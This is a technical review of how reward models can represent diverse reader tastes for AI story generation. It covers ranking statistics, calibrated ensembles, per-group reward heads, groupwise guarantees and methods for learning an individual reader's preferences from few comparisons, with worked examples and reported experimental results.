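Once a developer has a distribution of scores for each story, they still need a statistic to rank the stories, and their choice affects which stories rank higher. The table shows four statistics for P and S. The last column shows how often the generator would write P if it started out writing P and S equally often and the developer tuned it on the given statistic with a KL weight of λ = 1.

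| Statistic | P | S | Favours | P's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20th percentile | 2 | 5 | S | 4.7% |
| Median | 2 | 5 | S | 4.7% |
| Mean | 5.2 | 5 | P | 55% |
| 80th percentile | 10 | 5 | P | 99.3% |

The 20th percentile is the rating at the top of the least satisfied fifth of readers. Ranking by it suits a text that many people will read without choosing to, such as a caption in a public building. The 80th percentile is the rating at the bottom of the most satisfied fifth. Ranking by it suits a magazine or a list of suggestions, where readers pick what they like.

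Both rules ignore much of the spread of scores. Ranking by the 80th percentile puts a story that 21% of readers rate 10 and everyone else rates 0 above a story that everyone rates 9. Ranking by the 20th percentile puts a story that everyone rates 5 above one that 79% rate 10 and 21% rate 4. The 1st percentile worked well against jailbreaks, where it makes sense to block an answer over a small risk of serious harm. The 1st percentile would be a strange choice for fiction, because the most hostile 1% of readers could block a story.

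A developer could also score each work by its mean minus a penalty for spread, which *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* proposes as future work. P's mean is only 0.2 higher than S's, so a penalty of 0.06 times the standard deviation is enough to put S first. A negative penalty favours polarizing works instead.

Percentiles have one technical advantage over means. If a model stretches the top of its scale so that every 10 becomes a 20, the mean of P rises by 4 and the mean of S stays the same, but the order of the two stories at any percentile does not change. This is useful when the scale comes from comparisons, which give little information about the distances between scores.

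However, no statistic can match stories to the readers who would like them. A generator tuned on the 80th percentile writes P nearly every time, even for the 60% of readers who dislike it.

### Noise or division

A wide spread can mean that readers firmly disagree or that each reader is unsure. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat both as hidden context, and the method can't separate them. If every reader scored P at random, giving it a 10 on 40% of days and a 2 on the rest, the predicted distribution would look the same as if 40% of readers always gave it a 10 and the rest always gave it a 2.

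The right policy depends on whether readers disagree with each other or each reader's own judgment varies from day to day. If readers disagree with each other, the high end of P's distribution represents an audience for the story. But if individual judgments vary, the high end only reflects the days when readers happened to like it more. A developer who selects by the 80th percentile will then tend to pick stories that are hard to judge, and could favor one because its plot is confusing. The mean is the better guide in this case because the variation averages out over time. Repeated judgments from the same people would help show which case applies, as they would for a simple 60–40 vote.

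A wide predicted spread can also reflect the model's own uncertainty rather than disagreement among readers. Siththaranjan and colleagues intend the spread to represent hidden context, which remains even with unlimited data, and they explicitly exclude uncertainty that comes from having too few comparisons. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes variance as both a measure of the model's confidence and a way to represent disagreement. Its calibration test checks the model's confidence against one verified quality label per answer, which is a reasonable test of confidence but can't show whether a wide distribution matches a real split among readers. For a story unlike anything in the training data, a developer would want to ask several people before treating a wide spread as a sign of niche appeal.

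### Whether the same readers like both works

Suppose 40% of readers admire P and 40% admire another story, Q. If the same people admire both, offering the two stories together gives 40% of readers a story they admire. If no one admires both, the figure is 80%, and if admiring one is independent of admiring the other, it is 64%. Each story's score distribution is the same in all three cases.

The training loss also ignores this overlap, because it draws the two values independently even though a single reader judged both stories. If each reader rates Q exactly one point below P, P's admirers give Q 9, everyone else gives it 1, and all readers prefer P. But independent draws from the two correct distributions would give P only 76% of the wins, because 24% of the time the draw for P is low and the draw for Q is high. Training can match the unanimous vote only by distorting the spreads.

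A complete reward function doesn't have this problem, because it scores both P and Q and so represents a whole taste. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, fit a small set of such functions, called an ensemble, without knowing who the raters were. (Halpern also co-wrote the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.) Each function votes for the output it scores higher, and its vote counts according to its weight. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of outputs, the weighted share of functions that prefer A matches the share of readers who do. Exact matches are too much to expect, so they define an ensemble as ε-pairwise calibrated if

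average of (ensemble's share for A − readers' share for A)² ≤ ε

where the average runs over prompts and over pairs of outputs from the starting model. For P and S alone, two functions are enough. One prefers S and has a weight of 0.6, and the other prefers P and has a weight of 0.4.

The ensemble can be small, and the number of functions needed does not grow with the number of readers or stories. Suppose a developer could pick k readers at random and copy their tastes into k functions with equal weights. If a share p of all readers prefers A, the squared error for that pair is p(1 − p)/k on average, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one group of k readers must do as well as the average, so 1/(4ε) functions, rounded up, are enough. An ε of 0.01, or a typical miss of 10 percentage points, takes 25 functions, and a typical miss of 5 points takes 100.

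The argument proves only that a good ensemble exists, since nobody can observe readers' complete tastes and copy them. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), even for a single prompt with every vote share known exactly. They therefore use an approximate procedure:

1. Fit a first reward model to the vote shares, by minimising the squared difference between the observed share and σ(r(A) − r(B)).
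2. Subtract the ensemble's current share from the observed share for each pair, which leaves a residual error.
3. Fit another reward model to the residuals and add it to the ensemble.
4. Readjust all the weights to reduce the total error, then return to step 2 until the error on new data stops falling.

The procedure needs several readers' votes on each pair, but not their names. A few votes give only a rough estimate of how readers are split. If 60% of readers prefer S, a panel of four will choose it unanimously 13% of the time, and their votes will show no disagreement. Halpern and colleagues show that this sampling noise adds the same amount to every ensemble's expected error, so a developer can still tell which of two ensembles is better.

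They tested ensembles of up to eight models, each built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, on four datasets. Three contain human judgments of chatbot answers or summaries, averaging 3.5 to 7.6 raters per pair. The fourth, PersonalLLM, uses ten existing reward models in place of human raters. Ensembles of two to four models had a lower calibration error on new prompts than the best possible single function, and the gains tapered off at around six models.

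That benchmark is easier to beat than it sounds, because it treats a single function's preference as all or nothing. When votes on a pair split 60–40, a function that always picks the majority's choice has a squared error of 0.16, while an ordinary pooled model that predicts a 60% chance would have none. The experiment therefore supports using several functions over a single all-or-nothing one, but it does not show that an ensemble predicts vote shares better than a Bradley-Terry model.

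Besides the shares, an ensemble offers a set of distinct tastes, but the evidence that they are distinct is mixed. When Halpern and colleagues had each function rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts, the rankings differed, especially outside the small summarisation dataset. In their published examples, the functions' top-ranked answers to whether the Bible is based on facts varied in length and emphasis but were all cautious. For a question about the hardest sport, the first and fifth functions appear to have ranked the same answer first. The researchers did not report separate results for creative writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues gave each pair of excerpts to about 20 lay readers. Their data would have the right form, but it covers only a few hundred pairs, compared with 3,217 in the smallest dataset Halpern and colleagues used.

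For story writing and image generation, Halpern and colleagues suggest tuning a separate generator on each function and picking one at random for each request, in proportion to the weights. Readers of P and S would still get P 40% of the time, though a reader who wants P couldn't be sure of getting it.

They also prove that a developer can drop the functions that disagree most with the population with only a limited loss of calibration. This pruning is meant to exclude extreme viewpoints that most people would reject. In fiction, a function that disagrees with the population may simply represent a rare taste, so routine pruning would remove some of the minority readers the ensemble was meant to include.

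Pairwise calibration does not distinguish noise in each reader's judgments from division among readers. The theory assumes that each reader has a fixed order of preference. If all readers waver between P and S, a calibrated ensemble will contain a function that consistently ranks P above S, even though no reader does.

It also only partly settles the question of shared admirers. The table shows two populations, and each row gives one order of preference from best to worst.

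| Order of preference | Same admirers for P and Q | Different admirers |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q, S | 20% | 0% |
| Q, P, S | 20% | 0% |
| P, S, Q | 0% | 40% |
| Q, S, P | 0% | 40% |
| S, P, Q | 30% | 10% |
| S, Q, P | 30% | 10% |

In both populations, P beats S 40% of the time, Q beats S 40% of the time, and P and Q split the vote evenly. An ensemble that copied either population would therefore be perfectly calibrated for both, even though 60% of readers put S first in one population and 20% do in the other. In practice, the reward functions take the text as input, so they may score P and Q alike if the stories are similar, but that is a guess about readers.

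Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise votes aren't enough to work out how people would choose from larger sets, and they recommend collecting rankings or asking people to pick the best of several outputs. Here one extra question would distinguish the two populations, because readers asked to choose among P, Q and S would pick S 60% of the time in one and 20% in the other. Rater identifiers would also distinguish them if the same people judged more than one pair, since the developer could check whether those who chose P over S also chose Q over S.

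## Separate reward functions for groups of readers

An ensemble fitted to vote shares can reproduce the 60–40 split between P and S, but it doesn't show which readers each reward function represents. If the training data identifies the raters, a developer can fit a separate reward head on a shared network for each group of raters who judge alike. One head would score P five points above S, and another would score P three points below S.

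### Sorting readers and fitting heads

The shared network turns a prompt and an output into a list of numbers. A head is a list of weights of the same length, so a new head adds only a few thousand numbers to a model that has billions. Multiplying the two lists term by term and adding up the results gives the score.

Sometimes the developer already knows the groups, for example because readers signed up to a horror site or a romance site. Each head then learns from its own group's comparisons with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Otherwise the developer has to infer the groups from the choices. If there are K groups and s(k) is the share of readers in group k, the log-likelihood of the data is

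Σ over readers of log Σₖ s(k) · Π over that reader's comparisons of σ(rₖ(chosen) − rₖ(rejected))

The product over comparisons sits inside the sum over groups, so a single head has to account for everything that one reader chose. The usual way to maximise this is expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between sorting and fitting:

1. Start with K heads that differ at random.
2. Work out how well each head predicts each reader's choices, and assign the reader to the best one, or divide the reader between heads in proportion to s(k) times the product.
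3. Refit each head on the readers assigned to it, and update the shares.
4. Return to step 2 until the assignments settle. Repeat from several random starts, because the procedure can get stuck on a poor grouping.

Sorting readers into groups requires several judgments from each reader. Suppose two equally common groups disagree about every pair, and each head predicts its own members' choices 70% of the time. A single choice then identifies the reader's group with 70% confidence. If a reader makes ten choices and seven fit one head, the probability that the reader belongs to that head's group is 97%. If that group makes up only 10% of readers, the same choices give a probability of 77%.

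Adding a head cannot worsen the best fit to the training readers, so the developer should choose the number of heads, K, using readers left out of training. The developer uses half of each new reader's comparisons to assign the reader to a head and the other half to test that head's predictions. K is large enough when adding another head no longer improves these predictions.

Readers may also fall between groups. *PAL* (Chen, Rege et al., 2024) represents works as points in a learned space and gives each reader an ideal point. Of two works, the reader tends to prefer the one nearer that point. The ideal point is a weighted average of K prototypes that all readers share, so a reader can be 70% one type and 30% another. For a new reader, the model keeps the prototypes and fits only the K weights.

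### Evidence from simulated groups

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration of the sorting procedure. GPT-4 simulated the raters, judging chatbot answers by written descriptions of what each group liked. The researchers mixed 30 raters from each of two groups and fitted two heads, assigning each rater to only one. For each of three pairs of groups, the procedure had sorted every rater correctly by the fourth round.

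They also varied the sizes of two groups and fitted a single pooled score, which shows what the heads are meant to repair:

| Ratio of group sizes | Accuracy on larger group | Accuracy on smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the loss in accuracy for the smaller group occurs at a ratio of two to one. At that ratio and above, the pooled model predicts the smaller group's choices less accurately than a coin toss would. A generator tuned on separate reward heads also won more often with the smaller groups, again with GPT-4 as judge.

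In a smaller experiment, GPT-2 wrote film reviews for simulated readers, 80% of whom wanted cheerful reviews and 20% of whom wanted short ones. Training with the pooled reward produced cheerful, long reviews, while training with the two heads together produced cheerful, short ones. This conflict is easy to settle because Chakraborty and colleagues made each group indifferent to what the other wanted, so a short, cheerful review satisfies everyone. No story satisfies everyone in the P and S example. The simulated readers were also far more consistent than people, since a sentiment classifier and a length rule made their choices.

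### Heads from anonymous comparisons

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, fit several heads to comparisons without rater identities by applying the mixture to each comparison separately:

loss = −log Σₖ g(k, x) · σ(rₖ(chosen) − rₖ(rejected))

Here g(k, x) is the weight that a small network, the router, assigns to head k for the prompt x. This loss does not group choices by person, so the heads represent ways of judging rather than groups of people. An added term pushes the weights towards equality to prevent one head from dominating.

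The heads are attached to a reward model with three billion parameters, which the researchers kept fixed. One test used RPR, a dataset of chatbot answers in which each comparison has a stated criterion, such as storytelling or factual accuracy. Shen and colleagues trained ten heads without using the criteria. They then trained the router on 50 examples per criterion, with the criterion written into the prompt. For each example, the method multiplies each head's weight by exp(−loss/τ), rescales the weights to add up to one, and trains the router to output the rescaled weights.

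| Criterion | Single score | Best of ten heads | Heads weighted by router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 68.1% | 90.3% | 62.9% |
| Storytelling | 83.8% | 87.5% | 75.3% |
| Linguistic creativity | 86.5% | 95.2% | 85.6% |
| Humour | 88.1% | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Clarity | 47.2% | 100% | 91.7% |
| Factual accuracy | 42.3% | 95.8% | 85.6% |

Across all nine criteria, the router raised average accuracy from 65.9% to 82.2%, but the gain came mainly from clarity, factual accuracy and scientific rigour. The router was less accurate than a single score on three of the four creative criteria. The middle column shows that the heads did contain the right preferences, but its figures depend on using the test answers to pick the best head for each criterion. With 150 examples per criterion, the router reached 80.3% on storytelling and 88.1% on linguistic creativity. The test has only 53 to 104 pairs per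 criterion, so differences of a few points mean little.

The single score's 65.9% is also an unusually weak baseline, because its training data mixed opposing criteria without labeling them. When both models trained on a large, general preference dataset instead, the single score reached 80.0% and the routed heads reached 81.1%.

The ten heads fall into two groups. Six of them pick the better story at least 77% of the time but the clearer answer less than 38% of the time. The other four pick the clearer answer at least 90% of the time and the better story between 21% and 51% of the time. Two heads would still have been too few, since Shen and colleagues found that accuracy was lower even with five and levelled off with more. Extra heads did little to reduce the best head's accuracy, but they made the router harder to train.

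In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025), Luo, Yang and colleagues obtain heads without further training. For each comparison, they subtract the network's vector of numbers for the rejected output from its vector for the chosen one. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary next most, and so on. Each direction serves as a reward head, called a decomposed reward model. They used 550,000 comparisons and kept the first 100 of the 2,048 directions that a small Gemma model provides. To adapt to a new preference, they weight each head by exp(−loss) on a handful of examples.

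Using five examples per criterion raised accuracy on five RPR criteria from 71.4%, with a single trained score, to 90.0%. Accuracy on storytelling rose from 66.2% to 87.1%, and on humour from 69.0% to 97.5%. But 100 random directions, weighted in the same way, reached 84.8%, about 70% of the gain. On a larger base model, the better of two sets of random directions gave about a third of the gain. Much of the benefit therefore comes from having many directions and a few labelled examples to weight them, especially on the small model.

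Principal component analysis depends on the products z · zᵀ, which stay the same when the winner and the loser are swapped, because the swap only turns z into −z. The heads would therefore be identical if every rater had made the opposite choice. They mostly describe how pairs of texts differ, and a reader's taste comes in when the developer weights them. The method therefore requires few resources, but texts may vary a lot along a direction on which readers don't disagree.

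None of the three teams tested its heads on people reading fiction. Marco and colleagues came closest for fiction by fitting a model to each reader and grouping the models, but they didn't use the groups to train a generator. For images, Chen and colleagues tested their prototypes on Pick-a-Pic, a public set of comparisons between generated pictures, and matched strong existing reward models. They say that rigid instructions to raters hide differences between raters in such datasets, and they used colour filters to create artificial groups that disagreed more clearly. Pooling continues in recent image work. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a single Bradley-Terry model fitted to about five million votes on pictures from more than 100 generators.

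### One output for all groups

Accurate heads don't determine what to write when one output has to serve everyone. Suppose a developer has perfect heads for P's admirers and for everyone else. P scores 2 with 60% of readers, while S scores 5 with everyone. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group would choose S, the same safe story that a pooled score favours, so separate heads don't prevent blandness by themselves.

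Adding a story that the other group loves changes the answer. Suppose story Q is P's opposite, so P's admirers rate it 2 and everyone else rates it 10. The table compares ways of combining the two heads and gives each group's average rating of the resulting output.

| Rule | Output | P's admirers | Everyone else | All readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play safe | Always S | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Weight groups by size | Always Q | 2 | 10 | 6.8 |
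| Protect the worst-off group | Half P, half Q | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Draw a group at random by size and write its favourite | 40% P, 60% Q | 5.2 | 6.8 | 6.16 |

An even mix of P and Q gives both groups more than S does, so protecting the worst-off group favours two polarizing works over the bland one, provided the generator may vary its output. Weighting groups by size gives the highest average but leaves out the minority. Drawing a group at random lowers that average somewhat but ensures that each group's favourite appears in proportion to the group's size.

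No reader experiences the average of 6, since each story is a 10 or a 2 for the person who gets it. Someone who reads only one story may reasonably prefer a guaranteed 5. If readers can compare two drafts and keep one, the developer should supply both P and Q so that each reader gets a 10.

To protect the worst-off group, Chakraborty and colleagues find, in each round of training, the group whose head gives the generator's current output the lowest average score, and adjust the generator to raise that score. *MPO* (2025) equates this rule with maximising a weighted sum of the heads under the least favourable weights. If P's admirers have weight w, the weighted sum is 2 + 8w for P, 10 − 8w for Q and 5 for S. The highest of the three is smallest at w = ½, where P and Q both score 6. The rule therefore gives the groups equal weight here, although one has 40% of readers and the other 60%. If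 P's admirers were only 1% of readers, the generator would still write P half the time, lowering everyone else's average from 10 to 6 to raise the 1%'s average from 2 to 6.

Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so comparisons alone don't show which group is worst off. If the admirers' head happens to score everything 8 points higher, the admirers never appear worse off than the others, and the rule always selects Q. One remedy is to measure each group's gain over the average output of the starting model, which cancels any such constant. But a group that chooses more consistently still gets wider gaps between its scores, even if its members care no more than others do.

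### What a developer can promise overlapping groups

A product with user accounts can give different groups different outputs. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* analyses this case for groups that the developer defines in advance and that may overlap. A reader who is a parent, over 45 and new to horror could belong to three groups, but the generator has to follow one policy for that reader. K groups can produce up to 2ᴷ combinations of memberships, too many to train a policy for each.

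The proposed algorithm, groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF), keeps one policy per group. For each reader, it blends the policies of all the groups that reader belongs to. The reader then makes one comparison, which updates each of those policies. After training, a new reader gets the average of the blends that the algorithm would have used for that reader in each round.

GLHF guarantees every named group at once an average value of at least 1/D of what the group's own best fixed policy would give it, assuming unlimited comparisons and individual readers who follow the Bradley-Terry model. D is the same bound as for Nash learning, so at β = 4.6 every group, not just the population as a whole, is guaranteed at least 43% of its own best. The guarantee is much stronger when a group's members agree. If nearly all of them share a favourite that the KL limit allows the generator to write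 every time, the group's distortion approaches 1. If the named groups were P's admirers and everyone else, both would get close to 10.

Small groups weaken the promise. With m candidate outputs and T comparisons, the guarantee has an error of roughly

8 · √((m − 1) · H / (T · p))

where p is the group's share of readers and H grows only slowly with the number of groups. (This is the version in which the algorithm chooses the pairs to compare.) A group one-tenth as large needs ten times as many comparisons. In an invented case with four outputs, six groups, a KL limit of 0.5 and 95% confidence, it takes about 1.9 million comparisons to guarantee that no fixed policy beats GLHF by more than 55 to 45 within a group of 10%. All of them would have to concern the same prompt.

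In practice the method did well with far less data. One experiment took 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees and simulated one comparison per person from them. The groups were everyone, people aged 45 and over, women, people with limited coffee expertise, parents and people who work from home. The worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08 under GLHF and 1.28 under a single Nash policy optimised for the whole population. Serving the four coffees equally often, with no training, gave 1.12, so the Nash policy left the worst-off group worse off than chance.

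Coffee preferences, like story preferences, are a matter of taste, but choosing among four fixed items is much simpler than writing stories. The researchers also chose several groups because those groups' preferences conflicted with the population's. They note that their comparisons don't show an advantage over other methods that use group membership.

### How group heads fail

A head for a rare taste may have too few comparisons to learn from. It then predicts the preferences of its training readers much better than those of new group members, and its ranking of works changes when the developer refits it on a different half of the readers. The problem is worse when groups are inferred, because splitting a large group in two can improve the likelihood more than finding a group that makes up 2% of readers. The best remedy is to collect more comparisons from the small group. If that isn't possible,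 the developer can start the group's head from the pooled score and limit how far it moves from that score.

Heads can also learn traits that have little to do with taste. On HelpSteer2, another dataset of chatbot answers, each of the five heads that Shen and colleagues trained gave the higher score to the answer rated as wordier 83% to 93% of the time. A developer can test for this in fiction by checking how closely a head's scores follow word count and whether the head stays accurate on pairs of equal length. Luo and colleagues did not inspect their thousands of heads one by one, so some may measure something equally superficial.

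A rater who clicks at random gives an average loss of 0.69 under a head that rates every pair even, but 1.20 under one that is always 90% sure of a winner. Careless raters therefore end up in the group whose head gives scores closest to even, and they contradict themselves when they see a pair twice. If the developer then protects the worst-off group, random clicks are treated as if they were a taste. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* reports removing careless voters before training, which is sensible. But a filter that identifies them by their disagreement with the majority would also remove the readers who like P, so it is safer to check whether raters contradict themselves on repeated pairs.

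Demographic groups are easy to define, and Chakraborty and colleagues motivate their method partly by differences in age, gender and ethnicity. But a label can predict taste without changing what a developer would write for each group. Suppose 45% of readers under 40 and 35% of older readers admire P. Most people in both groups prefer S, so a developer who follows each group's majority writes S for everyone. In the coffee experiment, using the group labels improved the average rating over a single Nash policy by only about 1%, although the KL limit prevented GLHF from serving anyone just one coffee. Labels based on reading experience may do better, but Marco and colleagues' creative-writing students fell into both clusters. To test whether labels improve predictions, a developer can shuffle them among readers, refit the heads and see whether accuracy on new readers falls.

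One reader can belong to different groups for different genres. Someone who wants strange endings in horror may want conventional ones in romance, and a method that assigns each reader to a single head will get that person's taste wrong in one of the two genres. A developer can detect this problem by sorting the same readers twice, once by their horror comparisons and once by their romance comparisons, and checking whether many of them change groups. Shen and colleagues' router can change the weights with the prompt, but everyone who makes the same horror request gets the same weights unless the prompt also describes the reader. Giving each combination of tastes its own group soon becomes unwieldy, since two tastes in each of five genres make 32 combinations. Assigning readers separately in each genre needs only two heads per genre, but if each assignment takes ten judgments, every reader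 has to supply 50.

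## Learning one reader's taste, and what it costs

A developer can describe each reader as a mixture of likes and dislikes instead of sorting readers into groups. Learning that mixture is called elicitation, and most methods take up the reader's time.

### Shared features and personal weights

In the reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues, a shared network turns each output y into a short list of numbers φ₁(y), φ₂(y) and so on, called reward features. Each reader has a list of weights of the same length, and the reader's score for the output is

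r(y) = w₁ · φ₁(y) + w₂ · φ₂(y) + …

Suppose one feature measures how strange the ending is and another measures how plain the prose is. Story P has values of 3 and 1, and story S has values of 0 and 3. A reader with weights of 2 and 0.5 scores P five points above S, as P's admirers do. A reader with weights of 0 and 1.5 scores P three points below S, as everyone else does. A reader with weights of 1 and 1 fits neither group, scoring P one point above S.

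The developer learns the features and the weights in this order:

1. Collect comparisons from many raters, with an identifier for each rater.
2. Train the network and every rater's weights together on the Bradley-Terry loss.
3. Freeze the network.
4. Collect a few comparisons from a new reader and find the weights that minimise the sum of −log σ(w · (φ(chosen) − φ(rejected))).

The last step is ordinary logistic regression, which has no false minima and fits perhaps 32 numbers instead of billions. Nobody has to name the features or explain a choice. The features are rarely as easy to describe as "strange ending", because they are trained only to predict the choices as well as possible.

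Barreto and colleagues tested this on chatbot answers with simulated readers. They computed 13 properties of each answer, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and assigned each reader a like or dislike for every property. With ten comparisons from a reader who was not in its training data, the model predicted about 70% of that reader's other choices. It adapted well with 30, and further comparisons helped only slightly. The simulated readers never contradicted themselves, so the model would probably need more comparisons from real readers.

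That experiment also tested a way to personalize an existing pooled reward model with little compute, by refitting only its last layer to each new reader. This did no better than leaving the model unchanged. Features learned without rater identifiers apparently didn't capture what divided the readers.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), short for low-rank reward modeling, proposed nearly the same design at about the same time. The main difference is that each reader's weights can't be negative and must add up to one. The team tested it on both real and simulated people. On summaries of Reddit posts judged by 40 paid workers, LoRe used 50 comparisons from each new worker and correctly predicted 66.2% of that worker's remaining choices, against 60.0% for a pooled model. With more training data from the other workers, the gap narrowed, to 66.7% against 64.3%. On PRISM, the set of rated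 chatbot conversations, the paper reported 71.0% against 61.0% for new people who had each supplied about four comparisons. Accuracy rose steadily as new readers supplied more examples.

The PRISM result would be remarkable if it held up, but it probably doesn't.

### Does the personal part predict anything?

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found a formatting error in the code released with LoRe. The code stored the chosen answer as plain text and the rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen answer from the formatting alone. When Eldagla and colleagues corrected the error, accuracy in their replication fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model they started from. They report, citing private correspondence with the LoRe team, that the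 error affected the published accuracies.

Their own method splits each reader's weights into two parts:

w(reader) = w(shared) + d(reader)

Each reader's weights combine a part shared by all readers with a personal deviation, d. Setting every d to zero leaves a consensus reader, and the resulting loss in accuracy measures how much the deviations contributed. Weights can also be negative, so a single feature can represent both one reader's liking for something and another's dislike of it.

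The personal part did not measurably improve accuracy on PRISM or Community Alignment, the two large public datasets that identify their raters. In Community Alignment, the fitted model beat the original reward model by about three percentage points, and the shared part accounted for all of the gain. Dropping the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. The result was the same for people who had supplied at least 250 comparisons.

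The researchers then froze the shared part and fitted deviations for 60 new people:

| Comparisons from each new person | Shared weights only | Shared and personal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

The differences are about as large as their margins of error, and none favours personalization. With five comparisons, the personal weights seem to have fitted mostly noise.

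This doesn't prove that people's tastes are alike, but the method easily found individual tastes when the researchers planted them. In an artificial population whose members often disagreed, a reader's own weights predicted 91% of choices, while a single shared set predicted 52%. Adding an artificial preference to the PRISM data raised accuracy from 54% to 83%, so about 15 comparisons per person were enough to recover a taste of that strength.

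The planted tastes had an advantage, though, because the researchers defined them as directions in the numbers that an existing single-score reward model produces for a text, and the method used only those numbers. A real liking for irony or unreliable narrators may not appear in those numbers in any simple form. The failure of the refitted last layer in Barreto and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this. Both datasets contain chatbot answers, and people may differ less on those than on fiction.

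The estimate of 10 to 30 comparisons holds for readers who differ in ways the features can express, and nobody has yet shown that real story readers do. A developer can test this before asking customers anything: collect story comparisons from a few hundred raters, fit the split model, and see how its predictions change when the personal part is set to zero.

Some newer methods are meant to keep small samples from doing harm. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains a shared starting point for the weights so that a few comparisons move a new reader's weights in a useful direction. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for settling on one exact list of weights per reader with no measure of uncertainty. Tracking that uncertainty makes sense because, after three comparisons, a product should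 still behave almost as it would for a stranger.

### Inferring a taste without refitting

Other methods skip the regression. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train a network called an encoder to read a handful of one person's comparisons and return a probability distribution over a short code z. The reward model receives the code along with the text and scores the text for that person. Both networks train together on

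loss = average of −log σ(r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z)) + KL(distribution of z ‖ prior)

The KL term keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, so an encoder with little evidence should return an uncertain code. For a new reader, the product runs the encoder once and changes no weights.

The team built a test from chatbot answers with two simulated users, one who cared about helpfulness and one about honesty, and kept only the pairs of answers on which they disagreed. A pooled model scored 50%, the most it could score on these pairs. Variational preference learning scored 75% after seeing between two and eight of a user's choices. With four kinds of user, it scored 61%, against 53% for the pooled model. Barreto and colleagues tried to reproduce the conditions of the four-user test with their own model and got almost the same accuracy.

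An encoder is limited to interpreting new readers in ways it learned in training. In the LoRe experiments, variational preference learning improved little as new readers supplied more comparisons, because the readers' codes hardly changed. The formatting error makes those experiments weak evidence, but the explanation is plausible. A regression, by contrast, can keep adjusting a reader's weights as long as the reader keeps answering.

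A language model can also read a reader's past comparisons in its prompt and guess the next choice. When Barreto and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten comparisons from a simulated reader who liked or disliked adverbs, both models guessed no better than chance. Current models may well do better on taste in stories, since those two date from 2024 and a preference about adverbs is an odd one to have to spot.

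In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) train a model to predict which of two options a person will choose, given that person's earlier choices. They prove that a simple version can stay wrong about some new people even after unlimited examples, if it sees only which option they chose. This version averages the choices and applies one fixed linear correction, but the average levels off as a taste gets stronger instead of growing in proportion to it.

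The limit that Sun and colleagues prove applies only to the shortcut. Under their own assumptions, a logistic regression fitted to enough varied choices from the new person would recover the right weights. Their conclusion that binary choices don't contain enough information for this kind of adaptation therefore goes too far.

Their remedy is still interesting, because it uses a signal that costs the reader nothing. People choose faster when they have a strong preference. In a standard model of decision time, with choices coded as +1 and −1,

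gap in value = ½ · (average choice / average time)

They tested it on 42 people choosing between pairs of foods, and held some of them out of training:

| Earlier choices from new people | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

This could carry over to images, which people take in at a glance. It is much less promising for stories, because people spend most of the time before a choice reading, and a slow reader may be bored, absorbed or distracted. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times can be hard to measure reliably.

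*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) returns to adjusting weights, updating a small set of them when a reader arrives instead of relying on past comparisons or a written summary in the prompt. Its benchmarks again use simulated users.

### Choosing what to ask

Comparisons differ greatly in how much they reveal about a reader's taste. A comparison is informative when readers have firm preferences but disagree with one another. If every reader prefers the same story of a pair, the choice doesn't help distinguish one reader from another. Nor does it help if every reader is torn between the two stories, even though the choice is then as hard to predict as possible.

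Information theory makes this exact. Let H be the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The value of a question is the expected drop in uncertainty about the reader:

information gain = H(reader's type) − average over answers of H(reader's type, given the answer)

Suppose there are eight equally common types of reader, and people give the answer that fits their type 75% of the time. A pair that splits the types four against four yields 0.19 bit of information about the reader's type, while a pair that separates one type from the other seven yields 0.08 bit.

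Poddar and colleagues use this rule to pick the pairs that should reveal the most about the code z. It matched the performance of random selection with half as many queries. But they tested it only in simulated control tasks, such as steering an agent through a maze towards the user's favourite colour. They suggest it could transfer to language models.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study of questioning, measured a smaller saving. Its system, CAPE, asks people directly about their preferences, such as how much humour they want on a scale from 1 to 5. It first learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences tend to occur together. After each answer, it updates its predictions of all the person's other preferences, so someone who rejects a conversational tone is next asked about formal definitions. A separate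 language model then writes an answer to suit the predicted profile.

The tasks were medical, mathematical, commonsense and social questions, with simulated users who each cared about two to four of 15 listed criteria. On a scale where a generic answer gets 0 and an answer written from the user's true profile gets 100, CAPE scored 80.8 after five questions to the user. A model trained by reinforcement learning to ask its own questions scored 68.5.

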